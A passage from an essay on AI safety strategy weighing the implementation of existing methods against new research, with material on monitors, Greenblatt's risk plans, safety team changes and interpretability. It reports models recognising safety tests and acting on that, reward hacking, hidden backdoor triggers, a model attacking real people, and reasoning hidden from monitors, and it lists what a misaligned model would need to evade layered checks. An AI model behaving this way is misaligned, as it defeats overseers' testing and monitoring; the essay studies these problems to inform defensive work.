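Shah's typical team could afford to run the expensive monitor on only 1.5% of the company's AI use, and would have to guess which 1.5% was the most dangerous. It could run the cheaper monitor on nearly a third. Research that makes a monitor 20 times cheaper would therefore help such a team more than tripling its budget.

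Evidence from 2026 supports Shah on work that affects the product. The Gemini probes took at least 22 people, more than twice the size of the imaginary team, at a company that wanted the probes. Shlegeris's description better fits checks that only look for faults, such as the two-person-week check that Redwood Research proposed for Claude's training environments. But even this check would have made somebody's work harder, because the people who had built the faulty environments would have had to repair them. The asynchronous monitoring that Shah thought feasible resembles what OpenAI expanded in August, but OpenAI's staff had management's backing after a serious incident, and the team of ten would not have that backing.

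Safety teams can also get around the problem by choosing measures that improve the product. A company benefits from a filter that catches jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) whether or not it cares about misalignment. The team also has to know which measures are worth its limited goodwill. A former OpenAI employee wrote in the same discussion that many of the policies safety staff had pushed for, including some of his or her own, were useful mainly as signals of commitment and did little to reduce risk directly. This person most clearly wanted better security.

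### Planning for little political will

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, has extended the idea to a range of situations. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts them by how much political will there is to reduce the risk, and therefore by how much time there is for safety work. It covers five situations, though its title lists only four plans.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety work |
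|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

He estimates the risk that misaligned AI takes control at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan D is close to Shlegeris's scenario. The small team gets what safety research it can out of the company's AI models and prepares for a handoff, when AIs take over managing further AI development from people.

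Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D. The value of preparing for a plan depends on how likely the plan is and how much risk extra work could remove under it. Even perfect preparation for Plan A could remove only seven percentage points of risk. Under Plan E the risk is much higher, but hardly anyone at the company would use a new technique, so he thinks effort should go into increasing political will. Under Plans C and D the risk is still considerable, and someone is in a position to reduce it.

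Greenblatt doesn't expect Plan A to happen. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he puts the overall chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 35%, five times his estimate under Plan A. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him in July 2026 on a detailed version of the plan, built around a deal between the United States and China, which he called unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because even an incomplete or badly executed version would help. By then Plan D had come to mean a race to superintelligence, which Zvi described as the path the world was mostly still on.

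All these figures are one forecaster's judgements, and nobody can test them against past cases. The order of the plans is easier to defend than the numbers. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 also doesn't fit neatly into Plan C or Plan D. It was more than a company would do under Plan D, but far short of the months it would give up under Plan C.

The choice between implementation and new research depends partly on the plan. Ten years would be enough to develop new methods and bring them into use. A lead of two to nine months leaves time to use methods that already work and any others that people can discover with help from AI models. Under Plan D, a method must also require few resources and be easy to install. Few existing methods meet both requirements, so Shlegeris wants researchers to develop more that do now. This is new research, but a small implementation team would use the results.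 Redwood Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

In later work, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen are more pessimistic about what a good company could achieve. As *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises it, they assume a responsible company that has a lead of 1 to 12 months and managers willing to make large sacrifices. They say a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even then, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. Under Plan D, the safety team might be unable to stop the company from training ever more capable systems. It might then have to wait for stronger models before it could finish even basic research on a safe handoff.

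### How many people already do this work

In March 2026, Olson reported that 373 people worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. According to her full column, which Mint republished, the companies had declined to give numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources.

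The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. It counted people working on security and users' mental health as well as alignment. But it would have missed staff who say little about their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the figures were too low, but none offered a better one. xAI didn't respond. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" the number of people whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because it spreads safety work across all its key teams. If Glass.ai missed as many people as it found, the share would still be only 6.8%.

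For a job-seeker, the differences between companies matter more than the total. Shlegeris usually advises safety staff to stay at a company that has very few of them, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic because many people there will try to implement reasonable safety techniques anyway, so an extra person adds much less to that work. He thinks Anthropic may still be a good place for research that other companies can use.

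If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours assumes, a rough estimate is that the next person at a company with ten safety staff adds 11.9 times as much as the next person at a company with 119, provided safety work is equally productive at both. It is probably less productive at a careless company, which would block many of the measures that Anthropic would accept. But the careless company would have to block more than about 92% of a safety engineer's useful work before Anthropic became the better choice. If Shah is right that almost all useful safety work affects other people's work, a company that rejects every inconvenience might block that much. Much of the disagreement about where to work is therefore about how much a careless company would let its safety staff do.

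Not all of the 119 people counted at Anthropic are engineers who implement known methods, and a team of ten may be too small for the logarithmic curve to apply. The calculation also treats the two companies' models as equally dangerous, but a job-seeker should give more weight to the company that is more likely to build the first dangerous system.

### Teams that didn't last

A company can also disband its safety team. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Within a year, the company had dissolved the team and both leaders had left. In September 2024, OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up the team less than a year and a half later and moved its seven employees to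 other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and has since left the company.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, in July 2026, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left the same month. The company's head of ethics left in August after less than a year in the job (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026).

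OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI denies this and says it has strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff now handle the risks separately by subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The dispute is mostly over whether this counts as disbanding the team.

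When safety staff are spread across a company, an engineer who sits with the reinforcement learning team hears about a change before it happens and can fix a problem without asking another department. Anthropic gave much the same reason for disputing the count of its safety staff. The danger, as Constantin observes of OpenAI, is that no single team has all the relevant information. Anthropic's exposed reasoning may have been an example of this, if Redwood Research's guess about its cause is right.

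It is hard to tell how much protection OpenAI lost through these changes. The company greatly expanded its monitoring within weeks of the July reorganisation, so the new structure didn't prevent quick action after an incident, but it is unknown whether the old structure would have prevented the incident. This record gives people joining a safety team a reason to build protections that others will keep running. A monitor that the training software starts automatically is more likely to outlast a reorganisation than one that a particular team has to start.

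### Working inside or outside

Some insiders decide they can do more elsewhere. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within about a week in February 2026. Among them, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI, warned that the company was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare.

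Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies partly because they thought their employer was too careless. Most of them haven't criticised it directly, and their main reasons for leaving were that they found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another commenter counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI as reckless when they left. People who leave may have learned from the inside that managers will not adopt what a safety team proposes. They may equally have disliked a job in which a more patient person could have achieved something.

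Working inside can limit what a person says in public. Some companies have asked staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. Other pressures are much milder. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he showed the essay to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. People who work every day with colleagues who have a stake in the company may also come to share their view of the risks without noticing. These drawbacks are greatest for people whose main contribution is public criticism or policy work, and smaller for an engineer who would rarely have spoken publicly anyway.

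Outside researchers, who will far outnumber the ten people on the inside, can still help them. Shlegeris's advice depends on which companies are ahead. If one careless company leads the field, he suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over making their own models safer. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, safety staff at the careless ones should focus on preventing a catastrophe there and leave research for public use to people at other companies.

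Both strategies fail if the careless company ignores what others send it. Greenblatt and Larsen consider an extreme version, in which a responsible leading company stops making its models more capable, lets its rivals overtake it, and gives them its safety research. They think it plausible that the rivals would fail to apply it successfully, but warn that this is a suspiciously convenient argument for a company that wants to stay ahead. They also doubt any chief executive would agree to stop.

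A safety technique is much more likely to spread if it takes few resources to use. Greenblatt and Larsen expect competitors to adopt an alignment method if it takes few enough, but they expect companies that are racing hard to refuse one that takes many. Activation probes are an encouraging example of a technique that needs few resources and has spread between organisations. But Google's staff had to redesign them first, which took capable people, and a careless company with no safety staff would have had nobody to do it. This is a good reason to send the next engineer to a company with very few safety staff, provided that the company will let her make changes.

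## Where existing methods fall short and new research is needed

For some risks, AI companies have a method that works well but haven't applied it everywhere. For others, the best available method would achieve little even if applied perfectly. For a few, no reliable method exists. The table sorts six problems into these three groups as of late 2026, though the boundaries are rough.

| Problem | Best available methods | State |
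|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people made with hosted AI services | Filters on training data, prompts and outputs | Method exists |
| Prompts that trick or hijack a hosted model | Training against known attacks, classifiers | Partial method |
| Reward hacking | Repaired graders, monitors, changes to training | Partial method |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download | Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | Partial method |
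| Models that recognise safety tests | More realistic tests, readings of internal activity | No reliable method |
| Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | Monitors that read reasoning, debates between AIs | No reliable method |

### Where adoption is the main gap

Image-based abuse is the clearest case for implementation. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call the science of preventing it comparatively mature, but say that common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users can't easily remove are still missing. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse to "undress" people in photographs, but some commercial providers still lack effective protection. They cite a UNICEF estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Similarly, people can remove watermarks from AI-generated content,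 but the largest barrier is that too few applications use them.

Even here, adopting existing methods would solve only part of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that modified open-weight image models, which anyone can download and alter, had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Even if a commercial provider installs every known filter on its own service, people can still use downloaded models with the filters removed.

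The claim that existing methods could have prevented recent incidents should also be qualified. The summary of the Singapore Consensus says this of "many" incidents, but the body says that "some" were "likely" preventable by careful prompting, further training, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). In response, its contributors recommend, among other things, research into why organisations leave out safeguards they know about. Past incidents are also a biased sample, because they involve models that people more or less know how to handle. They are good evidence about where an engineer could help now, but poor evidence about what will work on much more capable systems.

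### Methods that work partly

Protection against jailbreaks has improved a lot but is still not dependable. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one generation of safeguards and several hours for the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. In a public competition that year, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial AI systems.

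The security company Gray Swan compares leading models on 17 tests, and the results differ widely. One test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions to change what a model does. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reported in December 2026 that these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Reward hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had the best result on one test and the worst on the other, so these gaps do not simply separate careful companies from careless ones.

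Bringing the Nvidia model up to the level of Gemini 4 Argon would stop about 98% of the attacks that now succeed, apparently without any new discovery. That makes implementation look very valuable, although some of the difference may come from the models' general ability rather than a safety method that Nvidia could copy. But a 2.3% success rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, there would be a 90% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Stopping persistent attackers therefore requires better protection than the best now available, which is enough only for casual ones.

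Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone can retrain them. Developers have tried "unlearning", which suppresses dangerous knowledge after training, but even versions designed to resist tampering fail after a few hundred steps of retraining. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data works better. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model trained on data filtered to remove text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as models protected after training. Developers have to filter the data before an expensive training run begins, and filtering seems to work less well against simple harms, such as offensive text, than against complex ones, such as help with weapons. A developer could adopt it now for biology, but there are few methods ready to adopt for most other kinds of misuse.

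### Tests that models recognise

To learn whether a model would sabotage a company's work if it got the chance, testers give it a fake opportunity, because a real one would be reckless. The result may mean little if the model notices that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test.

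A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a more direct measure of whether models act on it, taken from Anthropic's own audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic said almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

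The evidence doesn't consistently show that models behave better when they think they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what a test is for, and that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that believes nothing is real may also do things it would otherwise avoid. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which a model attacked real people during a security test, and found that the model often reasons, wrongly, that such people are simulated. So testers can't just add a margin to a test result on the assumption that real behaviour is a bit worse.

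OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so a company can use tests to choose between two versions of a model or to notice that a new one has got worse. But a safety case needs statements such as "this model would attempt sabotage less than once in a thousand opportunities", and tests can't support those. Apollo Research drew a stricter conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, whose outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results couldn't provide reliable evidence of alignment.

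Engineering can't solve this problem permanently. Scenarios that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so someone has to keep rebuilding them.

### Supervising systems that show less of their reasoning

The monitors that AI companies extended quickly in 2026 depend on models leaving evidence of what they are doing, a property AISI calls monitorability. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that oversight was likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties monitors rely on were getting weaker, "some faster than we anticipated" (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar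 trends in their own models.

Gains in coverage can be cancelled out if monitors become less effective. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of bad behaviour where it runs, and runs on half of a company's AI use, catches 40% overall. If engineers extend it to all of the company's AI use while newer models become so terse that it catches only half as much, the total is still 40%. Without the extension, the total would have fallen to 20%. Once coverage reaches 100%, engineers can't offset any further decline by extending the monitor.

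When an AI system's work is too difficult for people to judge, they need a way for weaker supervisors to check stronger systems, which researchers call scalable oversight. Researchers have proposed giving the supervisor more computing power, or having two capable AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Bengio and colleagues warn that these methods might not extend to systems far beyond human ability, and that nobody has verified the AIs that would do the supervising. They add that better oversight could also create risks, because a company could use it to train models more capable than people can reliably monitor.

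According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that researchers had no reliable evidence that existing safety mechanisms would keep control of more powerful systems. This is weaker than evidence that the mechanisms will fail, but a funder who pays only for wider use of today's monitors is betting that they will keep working, even though the measurements suggest otherwise.

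### Several imperfect checks

*Putting up Bumpers*, by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes a way to proceed without solving these problems first. The name refers to the rails that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Under the proposal, Anthropic trains a model with existing methods and audits it at several points, using many techniques at once. When an audit finds a warning sign, staff look for the approximate cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They release the model once the warning signs have stopped, and keep monitoring it. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the company has to change its plan.

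The proposal relies on two guesses, that this loop ends after a reasonable number of attempts and that a model that gets through is very likely to be aligned. To support the second, Bowman lists what a misaligned model would have to do to pass half a dozen good checks. It would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or in the internal activity that people can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities for harm from staged ones. It would have to do all this while people spot-checked its work, and without being much more capable than they are.

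Anthropic has gone through this loop at least once. In February 2026, its researchers discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after finding unwanted behaviour, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a summary of reporting by Axios. A later internal review found problems, including opportunities to cheat, in more than 10% of the environments then in use. The company was evidently willing to redo the training, but it had also missed many problems and had accidentally been exposing the model's chain of thought to the grader.

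### When the checks fail together

A set of checks gives more protection when the checks miss different models. If three checks each independently miss 10% of misaligned models, only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If they all miss the same 10%, the second and third checks add nothing.

Real checks will fall somewhere in between, and even a small overlap in what they miss makes combining them much less effective. Suppose 1% of misaligned models have a trait that defeats every check, such as the ability to recognise any test, and the checks are independent for the other 99%. Each check still misses 10% of misaligned models overall.

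| | Share missed by three checks | Share missed by six checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% of misaligned models defeat every check | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| Fully correlated | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, doubling the number of checks barely lowers the share of misaligned models missed. A fourth check of the same kind would lower it from 1.07% to 1.01%. A fourth check that misses half of all misaligned models, but for reasons unrelated to the others, would lower it to 0.54%. A researcher who finds a mediocre test with a different weakness would therefore reduce that share much more than an engineer who builds another excellent test of the same kind.

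Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that many alignment methods share weaknesses. They assessed whether each of seven methods would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability, or a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. The three cheapest methods to use (RLHF, feedback from AI models, and training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one) all failed under the same five conditions. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses would greatly increase costs or reduce performance, so companies are unlikely to choose them.

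The best affordable pair in their analysis was debate combined with representation engineering, which finds the internal pattern for a concept such as honesty and alters it. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses. But nobody has shown that debate works in a frontier model, and neither method protects against a model that behaves well in training and generalises badly to new situations. Of the seven methods, only Scientist AI does, at least in theory. It is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

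These are two researchers' yes-or-no judgements, and they aren't fully consistent. In their table, for example, they mark iterated amplification (in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs) as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in their text they write that it may be prone to both. They do cite one experiment that fits their judgements. Researchers gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and three standard training methods used together failed to remove it. Several AI companies have promised layered safety of this kind, but Dung told Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what it requires.

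Dung and Mai analyze ways of training a model and leave out the audits and monitoring that Bowman's proposal relies on, so their analysis doesn't refute it. The analysis is more relevant to his first guess, that the loop will end. Each retry uses the same family of training methods, and if those methods all fail for the same reason, the next attempt will probably fail too.

A pass is also less convincing after many retries. Suppose 90% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, aligned models always pass, and the company keeps trying until a model passes. If the checks together miss 0.1% of misaligned models, the model that passes has a 0.9% chance of being misaligned. If they miss 1.07%, the chance is 8.8%, and if they miss 10%, it is 47%. If only half of the attempts produce a misaligned model, the chances fall to 0.1%, 1.1% and 9.1%. Bowman accepts this point. He thinks a company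 with excellent versions of every check might safely retrain and test models thousands of times, while a company with only two or three such checks could be unlucky after a handful of attempts.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely the checks are to fail together, which nobody has measured. Evaluation awareness is a worrying possible common cause, because it could undermine red-teaming, staged opportunities and behavioural audits at once. Monitoring of real use and readings of a model's internal activity are less exposed to it. Bowman himself prioritises testing the checks as a set, by having a team that knows all of them build a misaligned model to get past them. If the team succeeds, the company learns which shared weakness to fix. Failure would be only weak reassurance, since a model could be misaligned in many other ways. This testing needs both inventive researchers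 and engineers who can run the whole set, and it seems a better use of their time than adding a seventh check to the existing six.

A broader version of the dispute was still going on in December 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that with the right choices AI developers can make the risks "very small". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Bowman concedes that his own approach has a ceiling, which puts him closer to Zvi on this than one might expect.

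### Research that can't be hurried

If the missing methods need deep new theory, that theory may arrive too late, as Bowman expects, and more money may not help much. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of alignment, argued in *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023) that adding researchers barely reduces the time needed to develop a long line of thought, because half-formed ideas are hard to hand to somebody else.

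Ord's idea of serial depth gives a simple way to put numbers on this. Suppose a theory needs *S* years of steps that have to follow one another and *P* person-years of work that people can share. With *n* researchers it takes

*S* + *P*/*n* years.

If a research problem requires six years of work that must be done in sequence (*S*) and four researcher-years of work that can be divided among people (*P*), one researcher needs ten years, five need 6.8, and a hundred need just over six. No budget is large enough to meet a deadline four years away.

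Some people conclude from this, as Ord suggested, that such research should start early. Others conclude that it is already too late and that the money should go to work that can finish in time. The right choice depends on the deadline, and a funder who is unsure can reasonably hedge. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the deadline is more than seven years away. A five-person project started today then has up to a 30% chance of finishing in time, before counting the risk that the theory is wrong. If it started two years from now, the deadline would have to be nearly nine years away.

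Soares's argument is also about a single line of research, and a funder can pay for several. If ten teams pursue unrelated ideas and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, although no team finishes sooner. AI systems that do research might shorten the sequence of steps each team has to work through.

Much of the research on the table's unsolved problems isn't this deep. The Gemini team's redesign of activation probes was new research, and Google used the results in its product soon afterwards. A study of whether test scores predict behaviour in production depends more on data and access than on a decade of theory. When the deadline is short, it is often more useful to distinguish quick research from slow research than research from implementation.

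### Interpretability teams change course

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, shows how existing methods can fall short for a research team with a long-term plan. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes the field's history. Researchers first hoped to find single neurons that each stood for one concept, such as cats. In 2023 they had early success with combinations of neurons instead, and tens of millions of dollars in funding followed. By 2024 and 2025, techniques that had worked on toy models were failing on real ones, and different teams' maps of the same model disagreed. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did at least as well as the maps.

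*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had then given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could make measurable progress. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely, and now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning reveals less, so researchers have to inspect internal activity directly. Another is that Claude has behaved in unwanted ways in real incidents, and investigators need to work out what it was "thinking". Tools that translate internal activity into text are now good enough to support Anthropic's production monitors, but not to serve as the main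 defence.

The people who knew the long-term plan best had the most reason to defend it, so their decision to do less of it is fairly strong evidence that they expect it to pay off too late or too uncertainly. It is much weaker evidence for implementation over research, because one of the team's new priorities is the unsolved problem of catching bad intentions that a model never puts into words. The calculation on overlapping checks also supports adding an independent check of this kind. The team has kept some basic science too, including work on how models generalise from their training, which Dung and Mai found to be a weakness in six of the seven methods they examined.

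The decision also reflects Anthropic's situation. It has incidents to explain and models to release, and its staff can examine the internals of those models. A university group without that access or those incidents might still do best to continue the slower work, particularly if the companies are moving away from it.

That work can still produce surprises. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of the units he examined had one main function. He counted a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units. If the result holds up, networks are much easier to interpret than the field had believed. Some people at OpenAI saw this as a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers reacted more calmly. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi takes a middle view, calling it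 an important update that doesn't mean interpretability is close to solved. Anthropic's team had already been changing direction for a year, and it still announced the change in December.

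## Who would do the work anyway: neglectedness, company incentives and AI labour

When Anthropic's interpretability team turned towards work that would be useful within 18 months, the slower work lost some of its best-placed people. An outside funder who supports that slower work is now less likely to be paying for something that would have happened anyway. Funders of implementation run more of that risk, because AI companies sell their models, and customers will pay more for one that doesn't leak their data, delete their files or obey instructions hidden in an email. A company therefore has reason to keep hiring engineers to fix these faults until the next one would cost more than she brings in. If a charity pays the salary of an engineer the company would have hired, the company can spend the savings on something else. Hardly anyone can sell a theory of how to supervise systems more capable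 than people, and rivals could read it for free, so outside money probably adds more to that kind of research.

### How crowding changes the comparison

Suppose 400 people implement known methods and 50 work on theory (the numbers are invented). 80,000 Hours assumes logarithmic returns, which means the next person adds *k*/*n*, where *k* is how productive that kind of work is and *n* is how many people already do it. Implementation has eight times as many people, so its *k* must be eight times as large for the next engineer to add as much as the next theorist.

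The threshold is higher still if companies respond to grants by cutting their own spending. If they cut 50 cents for every outside dollar that goes to implementation, but cut nothing in response to theory grants, a grant for one engineer adds only half an engineer. Implementation then has to be 16 times as productive as theory. If they cut 75 cents, it has to be 32 times as productive.

But the 400 people don't all do the same thing. If 370 of them work on protections that customers want and 30 on checks that no customer would pay for, a funder can treat the checks as a separate kind of work. The next person working on checks then adds as much as the next theorist if checks are only 0.6 times as productive as theory (30 ÷ 50). A funder can take this too far, since any activity looks neglected if defined narrowly enough. Still, the threshold in this example is 8 for all 400 people and 0.6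 for the 30, which suggests that "implementation" is too broad a category to call crowded or neglected.

The available head counts don't help much. Glass.ai's estimate of 373 safety staff didn't separate engineers from researchers. The eightfold figure therefore only illustrates how much crowding can matter.

### What companies publish

If commercial incentives steer safety work, the topics companies study should reflect them. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, including RLHF, 19 were about interpretability, 10 were about robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) and 9 were about safety evaluations. The remaining 11 were spread across seven other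 categories.

For each category, Delaney and colleagues asked how the research could help a company improve its reputation, comply with regulation and make its product more useful. RLHF fits this account of company incentives well. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, and companies invested heavily in it. Debate between AIs belongs to the same category but needed years more work, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to give it less attention.

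Interpretability fits this pattern less well because its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the number of interpretability papers may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than incentives that apply to every company. This weakens the case for theory a little, because if companies sometimes pay for research with no obvious return, a grant to an outside theorist can also replace money a company would have spent.

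They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas: the risks from many AI systems interacting, fundamentally safer alternatives to current AI, and "model organisms", which are simple models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. They were more hopeful about control, or preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. None of the 80 papers was about control, but they thought companies would take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its frontier models with tools, which is a form of control. The forecast was right about the direction. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring suddenly, which shows how quickly work can stop being neglected, and a break-in had more to do with the expansion than any outside paper did.

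In a broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities and found 1,178 about safety and reliability. The companies' safety papers were mostly about aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with what they considered high-risk uses and problems, such as medical advice, finance, persuasion and misinformation. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6%, so commercial incentives alone don't explain why these topics get so little attention. The counts are rough because they found the high-risk papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords.

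Both studies measure research, but the objection is about implementation. An engineer who extends a monitor to another hundred training runs doesn't usually write a paper about it. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, yet AI companies clearly filter the inputs and outputs of their products. The lack of papers gives outsiders little evidence of how much of this work companies do, or how well they do it.

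Nobody can calculate a break-even point without knowing coverage. Many businesses build products on an AI company's model through a programming interface, which may lack some of the protections in the company's own app, so the businesses have to add their own. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many businesses add these protections, or how well. The AI companies have usage records that could answer part of the question, but they also have reasons to keep them private, since a detailed log of failures would help anyone suing them. A funder could pay for a survey of coverage, but it may reveal little without access to those records.

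### Implementation that customers never see

Commercial pressure to prevent failures is weakest when the failures stay inside the company. Customers notice when a public chatbot helps a criminal, but they can't see what a model does during training. Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 exposed gaps in internal monitoring that fit this pattern, though incentives may not fully explain them.

Companies have even less commercial incentive to audit their training. Preventing Claude's graders from reading its chain of thought doesn't win Anthropic customers, and Anthropic had not set up the check that Redwood Research later proposed, which would take two person-weeks. A company that builds tools its rivals can also use pays the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit. The British government paid for one such tool, Inspect, and Anthropic gave away another, Petri. Companies therefore sometimes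 contribute, but a funder shouldn't rely on them to do so.

For safety evaluations, it matters who does the work as well as how much gets done. Companies want evaluations that regulators will accept, so they will pay to develop them. But Delaney and colleagues point out that companies also have an incentive to make the tests too easy. Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this, because a firm that writes easier tests may get more business. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists might need to fund evaluation research however much companies spend. A simple head count would miss this because it counts independent testers and a company's own testers alike.

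None of these gaps is permanent. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paid for a great deal of monitoring that had little commercial appeal before. Someone who starts work on an unprofitable check today may only make it happen a year sooner. That could still be the most useful work available if a dangerous model is in training during that year. If dangerous models are ten years away, she might do more good on a problem that companies won't solve even after an incident.

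Job-seekers are also better placed than funders to fill these gaps. An engineer can join a company and audit its training environments, but a funder can't pay for an audit the company won't allow. Funders can still pay for shared tools, independent evaluators and research that makes internal checks cheaper.

### Safety startups

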